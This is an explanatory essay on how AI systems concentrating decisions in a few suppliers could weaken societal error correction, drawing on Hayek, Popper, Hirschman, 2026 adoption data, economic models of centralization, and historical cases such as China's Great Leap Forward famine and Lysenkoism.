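# AI-centralized decision making and the loss of societal error correction

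## What is societal error correction, and how could AI centralization weaken it?

Societal error correction is the set of processes by which a society notices that a decision was wrong, informs someone who can act, and changes course. Examples include a court overturning a conviction and a farmer giving up on a failing seed. Firms and public agencies now hand more of their decisions, or the advice behind them, to AI systems from a small number of developers. Many of these systems are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and can advise, judge and act. If a few such systems come to shape decisions that thousands of people used to make separately, some of the existing ways of catching mistakes may stop working. A shared system may also make fewer mistakes and be easier to inspect and repair, so the net effect is an open question.

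To correct an error, someone must notice it, the news must spread, it must reach someone with the power to respond, and an alternative must be available. If any one of these conditions isn't met, the error remains. For example, a nurse may see that a standard dose is too high but have nobody to tell. The hospital may hear about the problem, but a national protocol may prevent it from changing the dose. Or the hospital may be free to change the drug but have no other drug available.

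### The channels

Different institutions perform different steps of error correction. Redundancy, which means having more than one decider, method or supplier able to do the same job, helps people notice errors, because when two offices reach opposite answers on the same facts, at least one of them is wrong. It also keeps an alternative available. Local knowledge, which people on the spot have and a distant decider lacks, helps with noticing too, and the economist Friedrich Hayek based his case against central planning on it. Dissenters make errors known, and an appeal brings an error to somebody who can reverse the decision. Competition supplies alternatives, and firms that ignore them lose business. Elections let voters replace the people in charge.

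The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) based a theory of politics on this kind of trial and error. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that planners know too little about a society to foresee what a large reform will do, so they should change one institution at a time, watch the effects and adjust. He called this method piecemeal social engineering. A government that changes many institutions at once cannot tell which change caused which result. Popper also thought that grand plans concentrate power, and that concentrated power is hostile to criticism, which leaves planners without the feedback they need.

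Popper defended elections on similar grounds. He valued the vote because it removes bad rulers without bloodshed, not because he thought majorities especially wise. He preferred two-party systems because voters can then see whom to blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that divided government in the United States often blurs responsibility anyway. An AI system from a private supplier could blur it further, since the minister can blame the supplier and the supplier can blame the ministry's instructions. Piecemeal reform does not strictly need many decision-makers, though. A central agency can try a new rule in ten districts and compare them with the rest, provided it makes the effort and lets people complain about the results.

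The economist Albert Hirschman divided people's responses to a failing organization into exit, which means leaving, and voice, which means complaining in order to change it. In a later essay on *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he recalled having treated exit as generally requiring no sacrifice, unless loyalty held people back, and voice as taking time, effort and perhaps money. He then discussed situations in which the importance of voice had been underrated. When customers leave, a firm can see that something is wrong but not what, and people can only leave if they have somewhere else to go. Voice can explain the problem but only works if someone listens. An unhappy bank customer can complain or switch banks, but someone whose government refuses her a disability benefit cannot take the claim to a competing government, so she has to rely almost entirely on voice.

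### Three kinds of centralization

Centralization means moving decisions from many decision-makers to one or a few. AI can cause this in three ways, which damage different channels of error correction.

One authority may decide for everybody, as when a ministry replaces the judgement of its regional offices with a single automated system. The United Arab Emirates' plan for AI agents in government raises this possibility. A single authority removes redundancy and leaves people no competitor to turn to. It can also weaken appeals if the same system hears them, and dissent if the staff who used to object have left. A democracy still has elections, but they are poorly suited to correcting one rule among thousands.

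Many decision makers may instead keep their separate legal powers but all use the same model, a state known as algorithmic monoculture. This can happen without anyone ordering it, since a hundred insurers that each sensibly buy the most accurate product on the market may end up with the same one. Exit and competition then still exist formally, but they mostly stop correcting errors. A customer rejected by one insurer can apply to another, but it uses the same model and rejects her too. Redundancy is also lost, along with the disagreements that alert people to a mistake.

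Deciders may also use different models that depend on the same training data, cloud provider or other supplier. This kind of centralization is the hardest to see. A hospital that gets a second opinion from a rival company's model believes it has redundancy, but that depends on how often the two models make mistakes on the same cases. Shared suppliers mainly threaten redundancy and competition, which may look healthy if judged by the number of brands.

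*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) argues that trying to build autonomous systems that surpass humans leads to centralization, because it rewards giving very few people a great deal of money to work with. Its example is GPT-3, a language model in which Microsoft invested $1 billion in one year through OpenAI, with a staff of about 150. The paper estimates that the ratio of money to people was roughly that of Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, in 1975. It predicts that this small group's worldview will spread with its systems and displace local expertise.

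The comparison applies more to who directs investment than to who makes decisions. A company does not set loan terms or benefit rules just by building a model. Siddarth and colleagues themselves note that Soviet planners left much of the decision-making to others in practice because they could not see the details on the ground.

### One wrong rule in a hundred offices, and in one system

Suppose a law grants a disability benefit to people whose illness keeps them from regular work, but somewhere, people start interpreting it to mean that any month of paid work proves recovery. That interpretation is wrong for people whose conditions come and go, such as many with multiple sclerosis, who may manage a few weeks of work in spring and none for the rest of the year. In this example, a hundred offices each handle 20 such claims a year.

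If the offices decide separately, perhaps 30 of them adopt the wrong reading and together refuse 600 people a year, while the other 70 go on paying. A charity that works in several districts sees that the same illness qualifies in one town and not in the next. A caseworker who has known a claimant for six years objects to cutting her off. Someone appeals, and the tribunal asks why this office reads the law differently from others it has seen. Other offices already use the correct reading, but the error has to be corrected office by office, and some offices hear about it late. If the correction takes two years on average, the offices will have wrongly refused 1,200 people.

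If one shared system handles every claim and applies the wrong reading, it refuses all 2,000 people a year. The charity finds no discrepancy between towns, because every office makes the same mistake. Caseworkers cannot easily tell a mistake from a policy, and one who does object has no power to change the software. People can still appeal, but finding the error now depends mostly on those appeals. However, once someone with authority accepts that the reading is wrong, the shared system makes it much easier to correct. One change can fix every office on the same afternoon, and if the agency has kept good records, it can find everyone it wrongly refused and pay them.

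On these numbers, the shared system does less harm if people find and fix the error within about seven months. If they take five years, it refuses 10,000 people. The shared system may also never have contained the error, because a legal team can check one rule more carefully than a hundred local readings of it. The harm therefore depends heavily on how long a shared error can stay hidden. An agency that spends its savings from automation on audits and a quick appeal is likely to find and fix errors much sooner than one that cuts both.

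Real benefit agencies have begun to use AI in this work. *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes a catalogue of AI at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The catalogue ranges from clinical tools to systems that help process benefit claims, which is a much smaller role than deciding them.

### The worry as a chain of claims

The worry about AI and error correction bundles together five claims, and evidence could count against each of them separately.

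1. AI will centralize decisions. Adoption and market-share figures bear on this, as does evidence on whether people follow an AI system's advice or merely consult it.
2. Shared systems err together. Researchers can put the same questions to many models and count how often they give the same wrong answer.
3. Human checks weaken. Staffing levels, the fate of appeals and experiments with planted errors can all show whether people still catch mistakes.
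4. The system does not correct itself. The test is whether AI can find and repair its own errors without outsiders pointing them out.
5. The loss is hard to undo. Here the evidence has to come from how institutions have fared when they tried to restore skills and rival suppliers after losing them.

Someone who gave each claim a 70 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, would give the whole chain about a 17 percent chance. That should make us less confident in predictions of disaster, but shared errors and weak checks could still do a lot of damage in a society that later managed to reverse course.

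An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture said that cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop, meaning a person who reviews what the AI does (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). This is one official in one department, but the official describes a shortage of resources, which training reviewers to be more sceptical of AI would not solve.

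### Adoption and concentration in late 2026

Estimates of the share of businesses using AI range from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten, largely because they count different things. The US Census Bureau asks a broad range of employers about recent use in any business function. By that measure, 24.6 percent of US businesses used AI in early October 2026, up from 17.3 percent in November 2025, according to Census figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, put the recent average for firms with at least 250 staff at 40.7 percent.

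*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 56.8 percent of businesses in payment data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, paid for AI in October. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used it. The highest figure comes from the consultancy McKinsey, but *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cautions that 36 percent of McKinsey's respondents work at organizations with revenue above $1 billion.

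Much of this use is shallow. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed averaged 1.5 hours a week with AI, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. In the Ramp data, the median firm spends $16.32 per employee per month on AI, and engineering teams account for 72 percent of the spending that Kharazian could assign to a department. Helping to write software is quite different from deciding who gets a loan. But customer support and related teams rose from 0.8 percent of that spending in June to 13.3 percent in October, possibly because of chatbots. This increase is worth watching because customers report a firm's mistakes to customer support.

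Government figures also need care. US federal agencies listed 3,611 AI use cases for 2025. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives this as a rise of 105 percent from 1,757 a year earlier. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* puts the rise at 69 percent, which fits the larger 2024 total of 2,133 in ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. Some of the growth comes from fuller reporting. Only about half of the listed uses, 1,818, had reached deployment or a pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). None of these counts shows how many of the systems decide anything about a citizen's case.

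The supply side is much more concentrated than the demand side. In October, 44.8 percent of Ramp's businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6 percent paid OpenAI and 6.3 percent paid SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. Since only 56.8 percent paid any supplier, at least half of the paying businesses must have bought from both Anthropic and OpenAI. This gives them some redundancy, though different teams may be using the two for different jobs. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that Ramp's data leave out free tools such as Google's Gemini and AI features inside other software, so Google's share is probably larger than it looks. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports a survey of the platforms on which companies build AI agents. Of 162 enterprises that named a main platform in August, 33 percent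 chose OpenAI, 24 percent Google and 11 percent Anthropic, so three suppliers held about two-thirds of the sample.

Competition among laboratories and the spread of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, both work against centralization. SpaceXAI gained 2.2 percentage points among Ramp's businesses in October alone. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from dozens of laboratories, open-weight models rose from 31 percent of the text processed in the first week of December 2025 to 78 percent in late November 2026, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending, and OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing to switch than most. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that open models can limit what the leading laboratories charge even without a large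 market share. He cites a model that Meta released for free in October and that runs on two desktop computers.

Open weights help error correction mainly by keeping an alternative available. An agency with its own copy of a model can leave its supplier, and outside researchers can examine the same model for faults. But a thousand agencies that download the same model still have an algorithmic monoculture, and no supplier can quickly correct all the copies once they are on the agencies' own machines.

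## Can AI gather the local knowledge that central planners lacked?

In the socialist calculation debate, economists disagreed for much of the twentieth century about whether one authority could run an economy as well as many separate firms and households. The debate produced the best-known argument for leaving decisions to people on the spot, which is that a central authority cannot collect what they know. AI systems can now record and process far more information than any planning ministry could, so the argument needs another look.

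### From missing prices to dispersed knowledge

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He accepted that citizens of a socialist state could use money and trade consumer goods with one another. His objection concerned production goods, such as machines, coal and steel. If the state owns all of them, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. Suppose the state is considering a new railway, which would make some transport cheaper but use up labour, iron and coal. Engineers can list the quantities, but without prices the planners have no common unit for comparing the savings with the costs.

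Mises was also describing a failure of error correction. In a market, a producer who cannot make something at a profit learns that other firms have better uses for the same materials. A socialist administration, in his view, could not judge a change either before or after making it. He made a theoretical exception for an economy in which nothing ever changes, because its planners could keep repeating an arrangement inherited from the market. He thought the state-owned firms that seemed to work in his own day did so because they could do their accounts in market prices and copied improvements from the private firms around them.

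In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936), the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that planners could find workable prices by trial and error. Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange* describes a scheme in which the government would own the major industries and a central planning board would set their prices. The board would raise a good's price when demand exceeded supply and lower it when goods piled up. If factories wanted 12 million tonnes of steel and the mills offered only 10 million, a higher price would lead some factories to use less and the mills to produce more. The board would keep adjusting the price until the two amounts matched, without needing to know why anyone wanted steel.

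Hayek asked in 1940 what would stop the managers of state enterprises from cheating. He thought checking their figures would require an army of controllers, as Jacek Kochanowicz recounts in his introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises.

Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) then made a more general objection. Economists could work out the best use of resources if one mind held all the relevant facts, but no mind does. Each person knows a few of them, often incompletely, and what different people know may conflict. Much of this knowledge concerns a particular time and place. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a plant manager knows which machine is idle. Such facts soon go out of date, and Hayek thought economic problems arise only because things change.

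Hayek argued that this knowledge could not reach a planning board because the board would have to work from statistics. Statisticians produce totals by treating items as identical when they differ in location or quality, and those differences may determine what someone should do with a particular item. Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, reads Hayek's argument as also covering tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use but cannot easily put into words or data.

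Hayek's solution was the price system. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of firms use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin. He accepted that a group of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge. His case for decentralization therefore depends on how much of the knowledge needed for a decision is local.

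### Computing a plan and knowing what to put in it

This debate involves two problems. The computing problem is that even planners with complete information would have to solve an enormous set of equations. The knowledge problem is how to get the right numbers to put into those equations. Faster computers have greatly eased the computing problem, but they do not by themselves solve the knowledge problem.

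In a 1967 essay, Lange wrote that his answer to Hayek would now be "so what's the trouble?", since a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He called the market a computing device from before the electronic age. But he admitted that some economic processes were too complex for any computer, and that forecasts of what consumers would buy still had to be confirmed in actual markets. Soviet planners found the work harder than he suggested. In his foreword to Mises, Yuri Maltsev recalls the economist Nikolai Fedorenko joking that even with computers, planners would need 30,000 years to work out a detailed and consistent plan for a single year.

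Modern computers are much faster. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (Samothrakis, 2020) found that planning for 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods would be trivial on ordinary hardware. Its method builds on a standard equation, x = Ax + d, where x is the total output of each good, A records how much of each good is used up in making one unit of every good, and d is what people finally consume. For instance, if steelmaking uses up a tenth of all steel, delivering 90 tonnes to customers takes 100 tonnes of output.

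Somebody still has to supply A and d. Samothrakis would have factories and citizens report their needs every day, and he assumes they will cooperate. But a manager who wants an easier target could overstate how much milk it takes to make a pound of cheese. Samothrakis accepts that the knowledge objection remains valid, but he thinks it matters little for food, shelter and electricity, because most people want similar things and their habits change slowly. This is a fair limit on Hayek's argument, since a central system can probably forecast a city's demand for rice much better than its demand for a kind of restaurant that nobody has opened yet.

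A comparison of planners and markets can easily leave out the knowledge problem, as a recent simulation shows. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a computer planner with two simulated markets in artificial economies of 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner received a slightly inaccurate estimate of demand, set production using the input-output equation, and prioritized essential goods. In the ordinary market, firms and prices adjusted over ten rounds. The other market worked the same way but with more hedging and smoother prices. A separate program then scored all three systems on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption and environmental damage.

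The planner did much better than either market. Its average loss across ten economies was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary market and 0.27 for the enhanced one, and the results were almost the same in five further economies. An automated search for conditions in which the planner would do worse than the enhanced market found none. In a simulated fuel crisis, the planner left about 8 percent of essential demand unmet, compared with 78 percent in the ordinary market and 67 percent in the enhanced one.

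Fernández Salguero warns that these results do not establish that planning works better in practice. In a typical simulated economy, 61 of the 150 sectors had no firms, and none could enter. Only the planner used the table showing which industries depend on which. The simulation also set the planner's score for rights violations to zero. Most importantly for Hayek's argument, the planner received a summary of the hidden local information that he thought was hard to centralize. The simulation therefore shows that a computer can calculate a plan with little computation once it has the data. Fernández Salguero proposes a fairer test that would give households, firms and officials only what each could observe and make the planner rely on their reports.

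### A model of when AI favours headquarters

AI could reduce the knowledge problem by turning what a local manager knows into data that headquarters can use. *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) models this with one headquarters and two local managers, who could be running two branches of a café chain. Each party makes an effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They then divide the earnings using the Shapley value, which pays each party according to what it adds to the possible combinations of partners. A manager who owns her café can still earn something if negotiations with headquarters fail, so ownership gives her more reason to make the effort.

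The comparison depends mainly on two quantities. The coordination gain, λ, is the factor by which the value of an extra unit of effort rises when headquarters directs both cafés together. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction, from 0 to 1, of the value a manager's effort yields alongside headquarters that she can obtain on her own.

Let v be the value of a manager's extra effort when she works with headquarters and only her own café. If headquarters owns both cafés, the part of her reward that depends on ownership is λv/6. If she owns her café, it is v/6 + αv/2, where αv/2 reflects what she could earn alone. Centralization gives her the stronger incentive when λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to:

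λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so meeting this condition is enough to make centralization more productive. When α is 0.5, the condition requires coordination to make effort more than 2.5 times as valuable. Centralization can also be more productive below that level if headquarters' effort matters a great deal.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig represent Hayek's case by assuming that only the manager can hold the local knowledge and that her café is useless without it. If headquarters owns both cafés but works with only one manager, it cannot use the other café and so gains nothing from coordination. Central ownership also removes the managers' option of running their cafés independently. Decentralization produces more in this case. But if AI can copy the knowledge, headquarters can own it along with the café, and the condition λ > 1 +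 3α applies again. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI is already making more knowledge transferable, for example by digitizing old records and learning from the transcripts of skilled workers.

They treat the computing problem as a separate limit. In a chain with N managers, headquarters can process only K of their assets, and it obtains the coordination gain only for those. If the managers are all alike, centralization produces more whenever:

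λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

If a chain has ten cafés, α is 0.5, and headquarters can process information from only five of them, the coordination gain has to exceed about 3.2 for centralizing to be better. If AI allows headquarters to process information from all ten, the threshold falls to about 1.6. Many chains that had good reason to leave decisions to their managers could then have good reason to centralize them.

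### Cookies, supermarkets and the forces on the other side

Some companies centralized local decisions well before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies built a system that headquarters used to tell each store when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said, "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level" (quoted in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig). Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and by 1991 its software was generating replenishment orders for each store, while central managers chose what every store would stock.

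Retailing as a whole became more concentrated over the same decades. The four largest firms' share rose from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to more than 40 percent today. Between 1977 and 2007, single-location shops' share of retail sales and employment fell from about half to about a third. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research showing that firms investing heavily in information technology tend to grow larger.

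All this fits their model, but it is indirect evidence about AI, since most of it concerns older technology. Market share also measures who makes the sales, which may differ from who makes the decisions. A national chain can let its store managers choose their own stock. If a hundred independent shops all follow the same software, concentration figures would not show that algorithmic monoculture.

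Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe several forces that favour decentralization. AI trained on past data may do badly in rare cases, where people still have an advantage. Signals take time to travel, so a Mars rover has to make some decisions without waiting for Earth. Contracts between AI systems will still not cover every situation, and whoever is present may need the authority to deal with the rest. Laws may require human oversight or limit mergers, and people may want a human judge to pass sentence. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

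They add that local decisions may work better in periods of turbulence, innovation or uncertainty, and they present this mainly as a feature of the transition to advanced AI. Hayek would have given this point much more weight, since he thought all economic problems came from change.

### The cost of a shared mistake

The Brynjolfsson-Hitzig model leaves out the harm from shared errors. Output depends only on how much effort each party makes and which assets they can use. The capacity K limits how many cafés headquarters can process, but headquarters never processes one badly. The model assumes λ is at least 1, so central direction cannot make effort less valuable. It also includes no benefit from rival judgements, because nobody else learns when one manager tries a different menu and does better.

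A small change to the earlier example shows why this matters. Suppose headquarters processes information for all ten cafés and sets one policy for them, which multiplies the value of effort by 2 in a normal year. In one year out of four the policy is wrong, and the multiplier falls to 0.4. The average coordination gain is then 1.6, just below the threshold of 1.61. If headquarters notices and fixes the mistake halfway through the bad year, the average rises to 1.8, which is above the threshold. The case for centralization then depends on how quickly headquarters discovers its mistakes, a factor the original model does not include.

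Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model leaves out mistakes by both headquarters and local managers, so the omission does not automatically bias it towards headquarters. If a central system made far fewer mistakes than the managers it replaced, the case for it would be stronger than their formula implies. But the model can't be used to show that a chain's gain is also society's gain. When ten independent cafés become one chain, other café owners lose ten separate trials that they could have learned from. The chain doesn't bear that loss, so it may centralize even when the loss to everyone else is larger than its own gain.

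### Knowledge that has to be produced

AI most weakens Hayek's objection to statistics, which was that planners lose detail when they treat different items as the same in order to total them. Walmart can follow each product in each store, so it no longer has to combine them this way. The economist Daron Acemoglu, writing in Project Syndicate in 2023, inferred from Hayek's objection that even an all-powerful LLM could not deal with the true nature of dispersed information. This seems too strong, because an LLM can read an individual repair log or customer complaint, though it still cannot use a fact that nobody has recorded.

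Acemoglu is more convincing when he argues that markets create information as well as process it. Perhaps nobody knows whether people in a district will buy fresh bread at five in the morning until a baker opens at that hour. An AI system could make a good guess from similar districts. But if it predicts that nobody will come and every baker follows its advice, no shop will open at five, and there will be no sales figures to show whether the prediction was wrong. If bakers disagree about the demand, one of them may open at five anyway and find out.

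A central system could run such trials on purpose. Economists and computer scientists call this exploration, which means accepting some immediate loss to learn about uncertain options. Headquarters could open three of its hundred bakeries early and watch what happens. It might learn more than independent bakers would, because it can choose comparable districts and record the results in the same way. But headquarters has to think of the trial and be willing to pay for it. Lange himself pointed out that the television industry created the demand for television sets. He was arguing that current prices are a poor guide to long-term investment, but current data are also a poor guide to products that do not yet exist.

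Changing preferences are less of an obstacle than they were in 1945, since an AI system can update its forecasts every day. However, the data do not capture every change. A customer who asks for something that a shop doesn't stock may leave without buying anything. Her request won't appear in the sales figures, although the shop assistant who spoke to her knows what she wanted. The shop could record such conversations and have an AI system analyse them. This would give the system more local knowledge, but would also subject staff and customers to much closer surveillance.

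Leaving knowledge with local people does not guarantee that anyone uses it. Gogoll describes a software developer who knows that a system keeps data for 72 hours after users delete it, but sees this as a technical trade-off and doesn't recognise the privacy problem. Prices signal a tin shortage to people who can respond, but Gogoll argues that organizations have no similar mechanism for ethical concerns. An AI system that checked all of a company's code against its privacy promises might catch what the developer missed.

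People may also stop producing local knowledge once it no longer benefits them. This problem already appears in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model. Suppose headquarters owns ten cafés but can process only five. Managers of the other five can no longer operate independently and get no gain from coordination in return, so they have especially little reason to learn about their customers. Raising K helps. But the model covers a single round of investment and leaves out what happens when the knowledge headquarters has copied goes out of date. If managers no longer gain anything by noticing that the neighbourhood has changed, headquarters will have to pay them to report it or find another way to observe it.

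Acemoglu's remaining objection concerns power. He points out that the companies building AI centralize information themselves, and that a large share of humanity could come to get its information from the same model. Hayek's followers have long used his argument to oppose regulation, but Acemoglu thinks governments may now need to regulate to keep decisions and information decentralized. He also doubts that a central authority with better information would use it well. He argues that Stalin had enough information during the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s and used it to extract as much grain as possible.

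## What do past planning disasters show about suppressed errors?

In several of the worst planning disasters of the twentieth century, people close to the problem knew that a policy was failing long before the government changed it. Hayek's concern, that planners lack local knowledge, therefore explains only part of what went wrong. In each case it helps to ask whether people failed to notice the error, report it, respond to it or find an alternative.

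### The Great Leap Forward

In 1958 China's leader, Mao Zedong, launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to outproduce Britain and reach full communism before the Soviet Union. Farmers worked in collectives, and the state took part of each harvest for the cities, for export and for storage. Estimates of the number of people killed by the famine of 1959 to 1961 range from 16.5 to 45 million, according to *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015).

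Local officials were under heavy pressure to report success. In Sichuan province, the state's grain collection fell from 1958 to 1961 while the figures officials sent to the central government kept rising, according to *Great Chinese Famine*. *What was the Great Leap Forward?* describes officials inflating figures at almost every level of the bureaucracy. In December 1958 the Communist Party's central committee reported a harvest of 375 million tonnes, twice the previous year's 185 million. The upheaval had wrecked the government's statistical service and independent local monitoring, so officials in Beijing added up what local party workers told them, as *The Great Famine* recounts. The leadership believed the total, although grain output per person had hardly changed.

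Output per person then fell by about 15 percent in 1959, but the government raised its share of the harvest by more than a quarter. Villagers could see the result without statistics, because communal kitchens that had served large meals suddenly ran out of food.

In July 1959, a few months before that year's main grain collection, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned of a possible famine at a leadership meeting at Lushan. Meng and colleagues know of no other senior leader who did so. Mao took Peng's criticism as an attack and purged him, and the party then purged or penalized more than 3 million members in a campaign against "right deviation". Anyone who could have confirmed the warning now had a strong reason to keep quiet. Many leaders also argued that if output really had fallen, the cause must be lax enforcement of the collective system, which made bad news a reason to enforce it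 more strictly.

The government had also removed other ways to get food by banning private grain stores and private markets and stopping peasants from leaving to look for food. It began a systematic response only in the summer of 1960, after a large share of the victims had died. Households could then store and cook their own food again and plant strips of sweet potatoes, and officials sometimes ignored black-market trade. In 1961 the government sent large amounts of grain to the countryside and began importing more grain than it exported.

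### How fixed quotas turned a poor harvest into a famine

Inflated reports are the usual explanation for the excessive grain collection. Meng and colleagues identified another cause that could have killed many people even if every official had been honest. They calculated that the countryside as a whole kept enough of the 1959 harvest to provide 2,329 calories per person per day, almost three times the 804 they thought necessary to prevent deaths. The famine therefore occurred because some places lost far too much grain while others kept plenty.

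Meng and colleagues also found that death rates rose most in the provinces that produced the most grain per person, a pattern that appeared only in the famine years. Officials had falsified harvest figures, so the researchers estimated production from the weather, the area and suitability of the land, and the size of the rural population.

The study's explanation is that the state set each region's quota in advance and could not easily change it after a bad harvest. Checking a harvest often took more than a year, so in practice planners worked from production figures at least two years old. In a simple example from the study, two farming regions and a city each need 100 tonnes of food. Region A normally grows 250 tonnes and Region B grows 170, but in one year out of five both harvests fall by 20 percent. The government plans for average harvests of 240 and 163 tonnes, so it takes 106 tonnes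 from A and 29 from B every year to give all three places about 134 tonnes.

In a bad year, A grows 200 tonnes, hands over 106 and keeps 94, so its people go hungry. B keeps 107, and the city still gets its 134. An equal split of the 336-tonne total harvest would have given each place 112 tonnes, which is enough for everyone. A, the better farming region, starves because its harvest falls by more tonnes than B's while its quota stays the same.

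To test this, Meng and colleagues used data on 19 provinces from 1954 to 1964. For each province, they estimated the harvest planners would have expected and subtracted the probable actual harvest. Death rates were higher where this gap was large. With no gap, their equation predicts about 10.3 deaths per thousand, close to the average of 10.7 in the three years before the famine. They attribute 32 to 43 percent of famine deaths to the quota system, depending on which other factors they control for.

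That leaves more than half of the deaths to other causes, and the calculation relies on a reconstruction of what planners expected. Exaggerated reports would also have made the quotas worse by raising those expectations. But officials could have corrected even a badly inflated forecast by measuring each harvest honestly and adjusting the quotas.

The fixed quotas were meant to discourage false reporting. Local leaders knew far more about their harvests than Beijing did, and they could under-report to keep grain or over-report to win promotion. A quota that ignores the current year's reports gives them less to gain by lying, but it also prevents an honest official from getting relief when the crop fails.

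### Would a free press have helped?

The economist Amartya Sen argued that no major famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a reasonably free press, because newspapers report hunger and politicians who face voters have a reason to act on it. Reporting and responding are both steps in error correction. China in 1959 had neither a free press nor an opposition party. Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess found some support for Sen's argument in a 2002 study of 16 Indian states, where governments responded more strongly to falls in food production if newspaper circulation was higher.

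Critics such as the political scientist Olivier Rubin point to deadly food crises in countries with elected governments, including Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Sen's defenders can reply that these crises were too small to count as major famines, or that the democracies were not functioning well, but using the second reply too freely makes Sen's claim true by definition. China has also avoided famine since 1961 without a free press. Meng and colleagues suggest that lower quotas, grain imports and the end of the most extreme policies may explain this.

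Sen recognized a large limit to what the press achieves. He and Jean Drèze calculated that, because India's ordinary death rate was higher than China's, India had more extra deaths every eight years or so than China's famine caused. Journalists report a sudden famine much more readily than malnutrition that kills a few people in every district each year. They could similarly miss an automated system that wrongly refused benefits to a few people in each town.

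### Lysenko and the Soviet targets

Some of the methods that damaged China's harvests came from the Soviet Union. Chinese communes planted seedlings very close together, partly because the Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko taught that plants of the same species do not compete. Lysenko rejected genetics and believed that farmers could change a crop's inherited traits by changing its environment. He drew much of his evidence from questionnaires completed by collective farms, whose managers had good reason to report success.

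Soviet geneticists recognized Lysenko's mistakes and said so. Police arrested the most eminent of them, Nikolai Vavilov, in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. In 1948 Lysenko announced that the party's Central Committee had approved his views, and institutes across the country dismissed geneticists and stopped teaching their subject. Lysenko remained dominant until Nikita Khrushchev fell from power in 1964. Because one authority controlled nearly all the jobs, journals and laboratories, biologists had almost nowhere to develop an alternative. One exception came in the late 1950s, when the nuclear physicist Igor Kurchatov took some geneticists into his institute, which the government needed too much to punish.

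In Soviet industry, errors often stayed hidden because managers met their targets. Factories made sheet steel too thick when planners measured it by weight and too thin when they measured it by area. Khrushchev complained that factories made chandeliers as heavy as possible because their plans specified tonnes. Managers also hid how much their factories could produce, since a good year usually brought a higher target the next year.

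In 1959 Aleksei Larionov, party chief of the province of Ryazan, promised to triple its meat deliveries to the state within a year. To meet the target, local officials slaughtered dairy and breeding cattle and bought meat from other provinces, and Larionov received one of the country's highest honours. Deliveries collapsed in 1960, and he killed himself. Moscow discovered the deception fairly quickly because it expected real meat the following year. It had no such automatic check on a factory that produced the right tonnage of bad steel, unless the factory's customers could refuse it.

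### Forests and villages that officials could read

In *Seeing Like a State*, the political scientist James Scott traced many such failures to legibility, his term for simplifying a society so that a central authority can record and manage it. His opening example is forestry in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, where officials wanted to know how much timber their woods would yield. In one early survey, assistants marked each tree in a sample plot with a nail whose colour showed the tree's size. They counted the leftover nails to work out how many trees of each size the plot contained.

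Later foresters changed the woods themselves to make them easier to count and harvest. They cleared the undergrowth and planted a single species, often Norway spruce, in straight rows. The first crop did very well, but it lived partly off soil the old mixed forest had built up. Since a crop could take eighty years to mature, the damage became obvious only after foresters had planted the second one. Over two or three generations, pure spruce stands lost 20 to 30 percent of their production.

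This mistake lasted a century without anyone having to punish critics. Peasants immediately lost grazing, food and medicines, but the foresters were tracking timber and revenue, which both looked excellent. A system can therefore pass every test its managers set while using up something they do not measure.

Scott's account of Tanzania involves much more coercion. President Julius Nyerere wanted scattered farmers to live in villages, where the state could provide schools, clinics, clean water and tractors. He first insisted that the moves be voluntary, but in December 1973 he made them compulsory. Soldiers and militia moved people, and officials burned houses to stop them from going back. Nyerere later reported that about 13 million people were living in 7,684 villages.

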